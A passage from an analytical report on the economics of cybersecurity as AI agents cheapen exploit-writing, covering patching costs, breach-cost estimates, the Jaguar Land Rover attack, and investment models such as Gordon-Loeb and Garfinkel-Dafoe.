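| Test the patch on a sample of machines | 24 | $1,728 |
| Get approval and schedule restarts | 10 | $720 |
| Install the patch automatically on 1,900 machines | 8 | $576 |
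| Repair 100 machines by hand, at one hour each | 100 | $7,200 |
| Check that every machine has the patch | 10 | $720 |
| Total | 160 | $11,520 |

The company spends almost six times the $2,000 that an exploit cost in Anthropic's Windows experiment. A thousand similar companies running the same software would spend $11.5 million in total, but an attacker would still need only one exploit to target them all.

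Most of the company's cost comes from the 5 percent of machines on which automatic installation fails. The total would be $5,760 if 1 percent of machines needed manual work and $33,120 if 20 percent did. It leaves out the users' time. If each restart interrupts someone for ten minutes, the company loses another 333 hours of work, twice the time its security staff spend.

Patching costs much less per flaw when one update fixes many. Stenberg's talk mentions a near-record Microsoft release in spring 2026 that fixed 167 flaws. Installing all the fixes together takes little more work than installing one, so the illustrative cost falls to about $69 per flaw, far below the price of an exploit.

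A company that patches in time therefore pays nothing extra when an attacker turns more flaws from the same update into exploits. But if an exploit appears before the next scheduled update and forces the company to patch early, it pays up to $11,520 to counter $2,000 of the attacker's spending, a ratio of nearly six to one. By the definition of the offense-defense balance, offense has the advantage in that case, and defense has it when the routine update arrives first.

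Patching more often helps a company stay ahead of attackers, but it costs more. The company in the example would spend about $138,000 a year on twelve rounds of patching, or about $600,000 on weekly rounds. Weekly patching would also give it a reason to automate the steps it now does by hand, which could avoid some of the increase.

### The race between patches and exploits

The cost of an emergency patch matters more if exploits usually arrive before routine patches do. According to Mandiant, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to below zero by 2024, meaning that, on average, exploitation came before disclosure.

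Organizations patch flaws much more slowly than attackers now exploit them. CISA keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, which organizations have strong reason to fix first. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that half of these were still unpatched about 55 days after a patch became available, and 8 percent after a year.

If organizations patch at a constant rate, as in Allodi and colleagues' model, and half the machines have the patch after 55 days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/55). The last column applies this formula to Mandiant's averages.

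| Period | Average time from disclosure to exploitation | Machines still vulnerable at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 45% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | 57% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 67% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 94% |
| 2024 | Before disclosure | 100% |

Around 2020, years before AI agents could write exploits, the average exploit began to arrive before half of the affected machines were patched. By 2023, nearly all of them were still unpatched when it arrived. An agent that cuts the time to exploit from five days to one therefore raises the share of vulnerable machines only from 94 to 99 percent. Agents will probably have a larger effect by increasing the number of flaws that attackers can exploit this quickly, because skilled people had time for only a few.

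Mandiant's figure, however, covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, a small minority of all flaws. It must also include zero-days, since the average couldn't fall below zero otherwise. If half of the exploited flaws were zero-days used 30 days before disclosure and the rest were N-days used 30 days after it, the average would be zero even though owners had a month to patch every N-day. Faster patching helps only against N-days, but a falling average may mean that attackers are using more zero-days, exploiting N-days sooner, or both.

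Some studies measure patching time from the patch's release, others from when a scan finds the flaw on a particular machine. Averages such as Glasswing's two weeks also leave out flaws that haven't been fixed. The constant rate in the table is too simple, because it would leave only 1 percent of machines vulnerable after a year, while Verizon found 8 percent of flaws still open.

Organizations also have limited capacity for this work. In a 2019 study, the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security found that organizations of all sizes could typically fix about one in ten of their open vulnerabilities in a month. If AI doubles the number of known flaws and staffing stays the same, organizations can keep fixing that share only if most of the new fixes come in updates they were going to install anyway.

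### Patches that break things and machines that can't have them

Patching quickly raises the risk of installing a bad patch. In the example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a patch stops work on all 2,000 machines for an eight-hour day. That would waste 16,000 hours, so the expected loss is 160 hours, as long as the whole installation takes. Spending 24 hours on testing is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least 15 percent. Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update reached about 8.5 million Windows machines. Many needed repair by hand.

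Testing a patch takes time, during which the machines stay vulnerable. A company can limit the risks of both a faulty patch and a long delay by patching a small group of machines first and the rest a day or two later, though even a day's delay is riskier when attackers can have an exploit ready within hours. It can also patch some machines sooner than others. An untested patch may be worth the risk on a server that anyone on the internet can reach, but not on an office computer behind several other defenses.

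Some machines can't be patched for months, or ever. Their maker may have gone out of business or stopped supporting them, as happens with old routers and factory equipment. A hospital may own a scanner that works only with an outdated version of Windows, and a power plant may be able to restart a controller only during a yearly shutdown. An attacker's exploit keeps working on these machines throughout the patch gap.

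The owner then has to replace the machine or keep attackers from reaching it. Putting it on a separate network can cost much less than a new scanner, but someone has to maintain that separation whenever the network changes. In its May update, Anthropic recommended measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second check at login and complete activity records. These would also help against attacks on weak passwords, like the FortiGate campaign.

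### The price of a failed attack

Someone has to watch for intruders exploiting the flaws that remain unpatched. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At $150,000 per person, that costs $630,000 a year, before software or cover for holidays and illness. The cost is nearly the same whether attackers try once a year or every night, which is why small firms have nobody watching at night.

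Each attack adds to this cost if it sets off alarms. The added cost of a failed attack is

*a* × *m* × *w*

where *a* is the number of alerts that analysts examine because of it, *m* is the minutes they spend on each and *w* is the cost of a minute, or $1.20 at $72 an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed attempt leads analysts to examine three alerts for ten minutes each. The attempt costs the defender $36, less than half of the $85 that the attacker may have spent on tokens.

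Attackers who use a cheap open-weight model can cost a defender more than they spend, even when every attempt fails. An $85 attempt costs the defender more than the attacker only if it takes up at least 71 minutes of an analyst's time. AISI calculated that a DeepSeek run of the same length costs $1.19, which lowers the threshold to one minute, about as long as an analyst needs to open an alert and dismiss it. These figures cover only the attacker's tokens, but servers and accounts would add little to each attempt if the attacker reuses them.

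A repeated attack doesn't always cost the defender as much as the first, because monitoring software can group similar alerts, and an analyst who recognizes the pattern can block the source. If analysts instead spent ten minutes on each of the PaperCut operator's 100 possible rounds of attack, the work would cost the owner of one server $1,200. To impose that full cost, the attacker has to make each attempt look new, which takes more effort.

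Defenders spend nothing on many attempted attacks because nobody examines them. This was probably true of most of the failed PaperCut attacks. More sensitive monitoring catches more intruders but also gives analysts more failed attacks to investigate.

Security teams already receive more alerts than they can examine. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts by the security company Vectra AI, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67 percent of them. When another alert arrives, a team in this position usually examines it and neglects an old one instead of hiring someone or working longer. This makes the team more likely to miss a real intrusion.

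That chance rises slowly if analysts pick alerts at random. A team with Vectra's average numbers examines about 1,480 alerts a day, or 33 percent of the total. A hundred extra alerts a day would lower that share to 32 percent, and an attacker would have to cause almost 4,500 a day to halve it. But analysts don't pick at random, and an attacker who sets off a few hundred alerts that look urgent could divert much more of their attention.

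## What does a successful attack cost its victims?

When analysts miss an intrusion, the organization may have to pay for a breach on top of what it spends on defense. It pays people to find out what the intruder reached and to rebuild any systems it can no longer trust. It loses sales while those systems are down, and some customers never return. It may pay a ransom, and lawsuits and fines can follow years later.

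An attack's cost to the victim can differ widely from its cost to society, because other people bear part of the harm and some of what the victim pays is a transfer to someone else.

| Cost | Who pays | Effect on society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and recovery | The victim | A full loss, since the staff could have done other work |
| Lost business | The victim | A partial loss, since competitors make some of the sales |
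| Ransom | The victim | A transfer to criminals, which may finance more attacks |
| Legal claims and fines | The victim | Mostly a transfer, apart from the lawyers' work |
| Fraud using stolen data | Customers or their banks | A transfer to criminals, plus the time spent sorting it out |
| Lost orders | Suppliers | A partial loss, if they can make up the work later |

The short-term costs of a breach can be a small part of the total. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the costs of a breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. Short-term costs came to $221.5 million, legal settlements to between $575 million and $700 million, and court-ordered security improvements to at least $1 billion. The short-term costs were about 12 percent of the total. More than half of the total went to better security, which could also be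 counted as overdue spending on defense.

### Four sources, four different answers

IBM's average of $4.99 million comes from a survey of 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers interviewed people across 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Interviews can uncover costs that never become public, such as lost customers, but the people interviewed have to estimate many of these costs.

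Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records, including lawsuits, company filings and breach notices. For incidents from 2015 to 2024, it found a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million. These records mostly show direct costs, so they understate the harm from each incident. But *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that serious incidents are more likely to leave a public record, which makes the typical incident look more expensive than it is.

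In a 2016 study, *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, Romanosky used an earlier version of the same database and found that a typical incident cost less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of the firm's annual revenue. Cyentia Institute estimates that the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. The median ransomware loss rose about twentyfold, to $3.2 million. Almost all of this growth came before AI agents could run attacks.

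Insurance claims show what insurers and their customers paid for cyber incidents. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) collected 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. The average incident cost about $325,000 at organizations with revenue under $2 billion and $11.9 million at larger ones. Claims data leave out uninsured firms and may also omit losses that no policy covers.

The lowest figure comes from a British government survey of 2,180 randomly chosen businesses, which Lukosiute and colleagues used for their estimates. Among businesses that had a breach with a harmful outcome, the worst breach of the year cost an average of £8,260, or about $10,700. A random sample includes many small incidents that other sources miss, but it can easily miss the rare enormous ones. This survey had cost data from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees.

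| Source | Whom it covers | Cost per incident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 breached organizations | $4.99 million (mean) | Relies on estimates by the victims |
| Cyentia Institute | Incidents in public records | $603,000 (median), $14 million (mean) | Favors serious incidents, omits indirect costs |
| NetDiligence | Insured organizations | $325,000 (mean, smaller), $11.9 million (mean, larger) | Omits uninsured firms and costs |
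| British survey | Random sample of businesses | $10,700 (mean, worst incident) | Can miss the largest losses |

The highest mean in the table is about 1,300 times the lowest, mostly because the sources count different incidents. Citing any of these figures as "the cost of a breach" is therefore misleading unless the victims are also specified.

### Why the average is so far above the median

Suppose 100 firms each have a breach. Ninety lose $100,000 each, nine lose $1 million each, and one loses $100 million. The median loss is $100,000, but the mean is $1.18 million, and 99 of the 100 firms lose less than that. Without the $100 million loss, the mean would drop to about $182,000 and the median would stay the same.

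Real losses are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones make up much of the total. A common model for such data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If that curve has standard deviation *σ*, then

mean = median × *e*^(*σ*²/2)

The mean loss in Cyentia Institute's data is 23 times the median, which gives a *σ* of about 2.5. With that value, the model predicts that 5 percent of incidents cost more than $37 million. The threshold in the data is $32 million, so the fit is reasonable. The model also implies that about one incident in ten costs more than the mean, and that the most costly 5 percent account for about 80 percent of all losses.

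The average of losses like these depends heavily on a few cases. If IBM's survey had drawn its 602 breaches from this distribution, about six of them would typically account for around half of the total loss. IBM seems to have avoided this problem by leaving out the largest breaches. According to databreachcost.pages.dev (2026), an anonymous guide to the 2025 edition, IBM analyzed breaches of more than a million records separately. If it did so again in 2026, that would help explain why its average is only about a third of Cyentia Institute's.

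The right figure depends on the decision. A firm should use the median loss for firms of its size to estimate how much cash an ordinary breach would require. It needs the mean to decide how much to spend on prevention, because prevention also helps avoid rare disasters. It should use a high percentile to judge whether it could survive a bad breach, such as the 95th, the loss that only one incident in 20 exceeds.

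Using IBM's average, a breach costs about 2,500 times as much as one of Anthropic's Windows exploits, but using Cyentia Institute's median, the ratio falls to about 300.

### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, an attack forced the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its computer systems. The company stopped production for about five weeks from September 1, including at its three main British plants, which together normally build around 1,000 cars a day. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that estimates the cost of major incidents, put the damage to the UK economy at £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion). It called the attack the most financially damaging cyber event in the country's history.

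More than half of the cost fell on JLR itself through lost production, lower sales and recovery expenses, according to City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack*. The rest, up to £950 million, fell on more than 5,000 other organizations, an average of less than £190,000 each. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* reports that the shutdown threatened to bankrupt companies in JLR's supply chain, so the average understates the harm to the worst affected.

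Suppliers lost new orders and also had to wait for money Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) already owed them. Nearly four weeks into the shutdown, JLR announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had restored enough of its invoicing system to start clearing a backlog of payments. The government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR to support its suppliers, which would cost taxpayers money only if JLR failed to repay. The Bank of England later named the attack as one reason third-quarter economic growth was slightly lower than expected, according to ComplexDiscovery.

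The £1.9 billion is the Centre's modelled estimate, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Its analysts use six measures, including the costs of interrupted business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. They rated the attack 3 on a five-point scale that combines the total cost with the number of people affected. Wells (2025) notes that the loss could be higher if the attack had affected operational technology, the systems that control factory machinery.

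Lost manufacturing is one of the largest and least certain parts of the estimate. The Centre put it at £108 million a week for JLR's British operations, or £540 million over five weeks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’*. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that other analysts had estimated JLR's losses at about £50 million a week. The two figures may measure different things, since a week without production reduces a company's profit by less than it reduces sales.

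The Centre also published its estimate in October, when the factories were still restarting, and early figures can change a lot. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019) gives the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, whose reported losses from an attack fell from $255 million to $84 million after a revision. Some of JLR's lost production may have been only delayed, if the factories and suppliers later worked extra hours to catch up.

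### Costs that fall on others

The suppliers' losses are an externality, because JLR chose its own level of security and the suppliers had little say in it. Suppose a security measure would reduce the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point. It would save the country £19 million a year on average, but if JLR bears 55 percent of the damage, it would save the company only about £10.5 million. If the measure cost £15 million a year, it would be worth buying for the country but not for JLR.

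If attacks became twice as frequent and the measure stopped the same share of them, it would save JLR £21 million a year, enough to justify its price. The benefit to everyone else would also double, from £8.5 million to £17 million, but JLR would still ignore that benefit when considering stronger, more expensive measures.

Contracts can reduce an externality. If a supplier's contract required JLR to pay compensation for canceled orders, JLR would have a reason to count the supplier's loss as its own. But a small parts maker that depends on one large customer may not be able to insist on this, and the other customers of its suppliers have no contract with JLR.

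### When defense costs more than crime earns

Victims' losses are only part of what crime costs society, because people who never suffer an attack still pay for protection. In 2012, Anderson and colleagues compared these costs for different kinds of crime.

| Type of crime | Yearly loss per person | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud | Hundreds of dollars | Defense costs much less than criminals take |
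| Payment card fraud | Tens of dollars | Defense costs about as much as the losses, and fear of fraud costs several times more |
| New computer crimes, such as fake antivirus software | Tens of cents for a common scam | Defense and indirect costs are at least ten times what criminals earn |

Spam was their most striking case. Preventing it cost $1 billion or more, about 370 times the $2.7 million earned by the network that sent a third of it. That ratio overstates the imbalance, because the $1 billion also went toward blocking other spammers' messages. If other spammers earned at the same rate, all spam brought in about $8 million and the ratio was closer to 120 to 1.

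Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software but only $400 million on law enforcement against cybercrime. They wanted to shift spending toward catching criminals. Arresting one large spammer helps everyone who receives spam, but no single company gains enough to pay for the investigation.

*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise and found the same overall picture, although ransomware and other new crimes had appeared. Clayton, one of the researchers, estimated that ransomware earned criminals $16 million from 2015 to 2017, but he thought the actual losses were several orders of magnitude higher.

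More recent estimates suggest a smaller imbalance. Lukosiute and colleagues put the worldwide losses of businesses and public institutions at about $200 billion a year, including about $125 billion spent responding to incidents. They estimate that defense costs another $100 billion. Response and defense together cost about three times the remaining $75 billion in direct losses. Individuals lose another $200 billion a year, much of it to fraud. These figures are rough because the business estimate scales up the British survey to the whole world and the defense estimate assumes that half of all security spending goes to prevention.

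The offense-defense balance depends on how much defenders must spend to counter each extra dollar spent on attacks, not on total spending, so it can favor defense even when defenders spend far more than criminals earn. Suppose the world's spam filters cost $1 billion and each extra dollar spent on sending spam requires only 10 cents of extra filtering. Defenders are still spending more than 100 times what spammers earn, but the balance is 0.1, strongly in favor of defense. It can also favor attackers when defense has been cheap so far, if the existing defense fails against a new kind of attack and is expensive to replace.

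### Small firms lose a larger share

Large companies lose more money in a breach, but small ones lose more relative to their size. The next table uses the Cyentia Institute's loss figures for four groups of firms. The revenue in the second column is an illustrative value for each group.

| Annual revenue | Illustrative firm | Median loss | Share of revenue | 95th percentile loss | Share of revenue |
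|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $50 million | $357,000 | 0.7% | $9.1 million | 18% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $500 million | $466,700 | 0.09% | $12.3 million | 2.5% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 million | 0.04% | $61.8 million | 1.2% |
| Over $10 billion | $20 billion | $2.2 million | 0.01% | $266.2 million | 1.3% |

All four firms could afford a typical breach. A bad one would cost the smallest firm 18 percent of its annual revenue, which is more than many firms earn in profit, but it would cost the largest little more than 1 percent. Across firms of all sizes, the worst 5 percent of incidents cost more than the victim's annual revenue.

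The costs of insurance claims are also concentrated among large organizations. Organizations with revenue of $2 billion or more made 2 percent of claims but accounted for 51 percent of the costs, according to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*. NetDiligence found that 24 percent of large organizations' claims reached $5 million, compared with 0.7 percent of smaller organizations' claims.

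Surnow argues that AI will shift more of the burden of cyberattacks onto small and foreign firms. For two months after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, only about 50 organizations could use it, and when access later expanded to about 200, most of the additions were large multinational companies. Small firms may also be unable to afford the tokens and staff needed to use such models, and the US government has tried to keep foreign firms from using some of them. If the best-defended companies become harder to attack, criminals may turn to small firms in the United States and rich firms abroad. Surnow adds that security costs could then keep new competitors out of some markets.

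The part about access is the weaker half of this argument. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months, so a firm without access to the best model may soon get a similar one, although attackers get it at the same time. Restrictions on foreign firms depend on American policy, which has already changed once. Lohn expects widely available AI to help small organizations catch up with the best-defended companies.

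The staff shortage is harder to overcome, because someone still has to check what a model finds and install the fixes. The trend before AI agents also fits Surnow's prediction. The Cyentia Institute estimates that the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled since 2008 for firms with under $100 million in revenue, and has fallen for those with over $100 billion.

The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) found, however, that mid-sized financial firms scored lower on security than both smaller and larger ones. A mid-sized firm may have enough money to attract attackers but not enough to pay for a large company's defenses.

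### Do attacks run by AI cost more?

IBM reports that AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, about $1 million more than breaches in general. Most of the AI-enabled breaches involved malicious software made with AI or deepfakes, which are convincing fake voices or videos. IBM gives no separate figure for attacks run by AI agents, and its data end in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview appeared.

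The extra $1 million may also be due to differences between the victims. Attacks using AI were most concentrated in financial services and energy, and the average breach in financial services cost $6.3 million whether or not AI was involved. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing similar firms that suffered similar attacks with and without it.

Agents could make individual breaches more expensive, for example by finding the most damaging files before anyone notices the intrusion. They could also lower the average cost of a breach while raising total losses, by making small firms worth attacking. Suppose that 1,000 breaches a year cost $1 million each, and agents add 2,000 breaches of small firms at $200,000 each. The average cost falls to about $467,000, while the total rises by 40 percent, to $1.4 billion.

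Estimates of the global cost of cybercrime are too uncertain to show whether AI has increased it. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised it by 20 percent, the additional $100 billion in harm would be impossible to detect in such data. They suggest tracking a representative set of crimes instead and having a panel of experts judge how much AI has added to each.

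The 440 PaperCut victims could provide some of the missing evidence. GreyNoise recorded how far the agents got into each network, so researchers could compare the victims' costs with those of similar organizations that were attacked by hand. No figures for the cost of the break-ins are public yet.

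## How much should a defender spend when attacks become cheaper?

Security spending can reduce a firm's expected losses, but at some point another dollar prevents less than a dollar of damage. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced the standard model for finding that point.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Suppose a breach would cost a firm *L*, and the chance of a breach this year is *v* if the firm spends nothing more on security. Its expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the chance to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the net benefit is

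[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending lowers it to zero. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

They studied two kinds of function, in which *α* and *β* measure how effective the spending is:

*S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*  and  *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

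For both, the best spending is at most 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 percent.

The second function shows where this limit comes from. Each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so *S* = *ve*^(−*kz*) for some rate *k*. The best spending as a share of expected loss is then ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*. This share peaks at 1/*e* when security is moderately effective, because a small sum removes most of the risk when security is very effective, and hardly any is worth buying when it is very ineffective.

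The mid-sized firm in the earlier example loses $400,000 in a breach. Suppose cheaper attacks raise its yearly chance of a breach from 10 to 30 percent. The table uses the first function with *β* = 1.

| Illustrative figures | 10% chance of breach | 30% chance of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without new spending | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Ceiling on spending (37%) | $14,700 | $44,100 |
| Best spending if $10,000 halves the risk | $10,000 | $24,600 |
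| Chance of breach after that spending | 5% | 8.7% |
| Best spending if halving the risk takes $100,000 | $0 | $9,500 |

When the threat triples, the ceiling on spending triples too, but the best spending in the third row rises only about two and a half times. Even at that level of spending, the firm is more exposed than before. In the last row, which uses the effectiveness Gordon and Loeb assumed in their own examples, security isn't worth buying until attacks become more likely.

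A greater threat doesn't always justify more spending. Using the second function with the same effectiveness and a potential loss of $400,000, Gordon and Loeb found that spending pays only when the chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. Above that range, protection costs more than it saves. They give the example of a planned business sale that too many people know about for secrecy to be practical.

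A firm can apply the model by comparing each additional sum it might spend with the loss that sum would prevent. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) does this for an imaginary manufacturer that spends $1 million at a time. The manufacturer spends $4 million to protect a $100 million database with a 60 percent chance of a breach. It spends less on an equally valuable database with an 80 percent chance, because the first few million dollars remove nearly all of that database's risk.

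### When the best spending exceeds 37 percent

Mathematicians later proved that the 37 percent rule holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Some security measures don't meet this condition.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considered a risk that a firm can eliminate by spending a sum *b*. If the firm spends a smaller sum *z*, the chance of a breach is *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*. The best spending can then be as much as ((*k* − 1)/*k*)^(*k* − 1) of the expected loss. This share approaches 50 percent as *k* falls toward 2, the lowest value that fits Gordon and Loeb's conditions. If the function can be slightly less smooth than they required, *k* can approach 1 and the share approaches 100 percent.

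For example, suppose an old server accounts for $40,000 of expected losses and a $39,000 replacement would eliminate them. The replacement is worth buying, even though it costs 97.5 percent of the expected loss. Hausken had already found other exceptions, including cases in which the first dollars spent accomplish little. Putting vulnerable machines on a separate network can be one of these cases, because a partial separation may not stop any attackers.

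Gordon and Loeb explicitly excluded large fixed costs, so these examples don't contradict their result for the two functions they studied. But a firm that treats 37 percent as a general limit could reject its best options.

### An attacker who responds

Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat fixed, so nothing the firm does changes how often anyone attacks it. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who sees the firm's defenses and chooses the most profitable number of attempts. If each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *s* and can bring in *G*, the attacker gives up when

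*s* ≤ 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*)

When attempts are cheap, this is nearly the same as the earlier condition for a profitable attack. The AI agent in the example pays $85 per attempt for a possible $10,000, so it gives up when its success rate falls to about 0.85 percent. Above that rate, Ebel and Mitra's formulas give these results:

| Success rate per attempt (illustrative) | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of a breach | Firm's expected loss |
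|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 83% | $334,000 |
| 2.5% | 43 | 66% | $266,000 |
| 1.25% | 31 | 32% | $130,000 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 0% | $0 |

The first time the firm halves the attacker's success rate, the attacker compensates with more attempts, so the expected loss falls by only $68,000. Halving the rate again saves another $136,000. The marginal benefit of security spending therefore rises over this range, contrary to the Gordon–Loeb assumption of diminishing returns.

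Suppose each halving costs $100,000. A firm that ignored the attacker's response would expect each halving to cut its loss in half, and would spend about $121,000, or 36 percent of its expected loss. Its spending and remaining expected loss would total about $365,000, more than its expected loss if it spent nothing. If it instead spent $256,000, or 77 percent of the expected loss, the attacker would give up. Ebel and Mitra call this $256,000 the price of deterrence. They find that the best amount to spend is generally well above what the Gordon–Loeb model implies, and can jump when conditions change slightly.

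Cheaper attacks make deterrence more expensive. If an attempt by the agent cost a quarter as much, about $21, deterrence would cost $456,000. The firm would do better to spend nothing on lowering the success rate and accept an expected loss of $383,000. Backups, which reduce the damage from a breach, might then be a better use of its money.

These decisions change less sharply in practice than in the model. A real attacker doesn't know the exact success rate, and many attempts fail for the same reason, which makes retrying less useful than the formula implies. Firms also face attackers with different costs and aims, so stronger defenses would usually deter only some of them.

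Attackers can also use AI to make existing defenses less effective, for instance by learning to evade a detection system. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this alongside AI's direct help to attackers. The more a firm has invested in defenses, the more an attacker gains by weakening them. An extra dollar of defense is therefore worth less than tests against today's attackers suggest.

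### More searching on both sides

AI makes searching for flaws cheaper for defenders too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when attackers and defenders both search more, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model, software contains *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random. An attacker can use a flaw as a zero-day only if defenders have missed it, so the expected number of zero-days is

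*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds a share *x*, attackers find 100*x*(1 − *x*) that defenders missed. This comes to 9 when each side finds 10 percent, 25 at 50 percent and 9 at 90 percent. When both sides find little, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. When defenders have found nearly everything, few flaws are left to exploit.

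Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground warfare. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. But they doubt that the pattern applies to missile defense, because a ship probably can't launch enough interceptors to block every path to the ship.

### Sparse and dense searching

For most of the history of software, attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the code, because skilled people were scarce and automated testing tools took a lot of work to set up. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports estimates that the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlapped by 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature products. Fixing a flaw therefore rarely took one away from an attacker.

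AI agents can let attackers and defenders each examine most of the code and find most of its flaws. One published guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. This guess is based on the assumptions that severe flaws are usually easy to spot and that nobody had searched most of this code for them before.

If attackers and defenders each independently found 70 to 80 percent of flaws, attackers would hold 16 to 21 of every 100 flaws as zero-days. That is fewer than the peak of 25, but more than the 9 they would hold if each side found only 10 percent. Defenders would have to find about 90 percent to bring the number back down to 9.

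The number could be much smaller if both sides use similar models and so find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automated tools might increase this overlap, which would favor defenders. In the extreme case, both sides use the same model, which can find only 75 of 100 flaws. If they run it long enough, both find the same 75, and attackers have no zero-days once defenders have fixed them.

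But a later model may find some of the other 25, and whoever uses that model first has an advantage. Contrast Security's repeated scans overlapped little, which also suggests that a single run misses a lot, although many of those findings were false.

One way to test the 70 to 80 percent guess is to compare the results of two independent searches of the same code. Suppose the first finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found half of the first search's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. Searches with similar models would tend to find the same flaws and make the total look too small, so the two methods should be as different as possible. The growth in Glasswing's candidates between May and November can't settle the question, because some of the new candidates may come from code that nobody had scanned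 before.

### New flaws and missing patches

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes a fixed stock of flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computation to consider how flaws might instead be dense in the mathematical sense, making the supply practically inexhaustible. Defenders would then benefit less from finding any particular flaw. Even if each program has a limited number of flaws, developers keep adding code, and Murphy and Stone note that security fixes can introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

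The average number of open flaws is the number that arrive each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this number and finds that it stays the same if AI speeds up attack and defense equally, but rises sharply if only attackers use AI.

Attacks can increase even if the number of open flaws stays the same. Suppose that 100 flaws come to light each month, each stays open for a month, and attackers exploit 2 percent of them before they are closed. If discovery, repair and attack all speed up fourfold, 400 flaws come to light each month and each stays open for about a week. About 100 are still open at any time, but attackers now exploit eight a month instead of two.

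*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that the number of attackers can grow while a flaw remains open. In one of its models, defenders can keep exploitation under control only if they both discover and patch flaws faster than attackers multiply. In a numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but exploitation still grows without limit because discovery is too slow.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In practice, someone has to install the fix, and publishing the fix helps attackers find the flaw. If a system is missing a share *u* of fixes, attackers can use 100*xu* N-days against it in addition to the zero-days. The table assumes that attackers can exploit every flaw that has a fix.

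| Share of flaws each side finds | Zero-days | Usable flaws, 5% of fixes missing | Usable flaws, 50% of fixes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 | 54 |

More searching for flaws eventually protects an organization that installs nearly every fix, but it raises the number of usable flaws from 14 to 54 for an organization that is missing half the fixes. An organization could realistically be that far behind during a large wave of fixes, since those in Verizon's data took 55 days to install half of them. Such organizations become safer as they catch up, but machines that can't receive patches don't.

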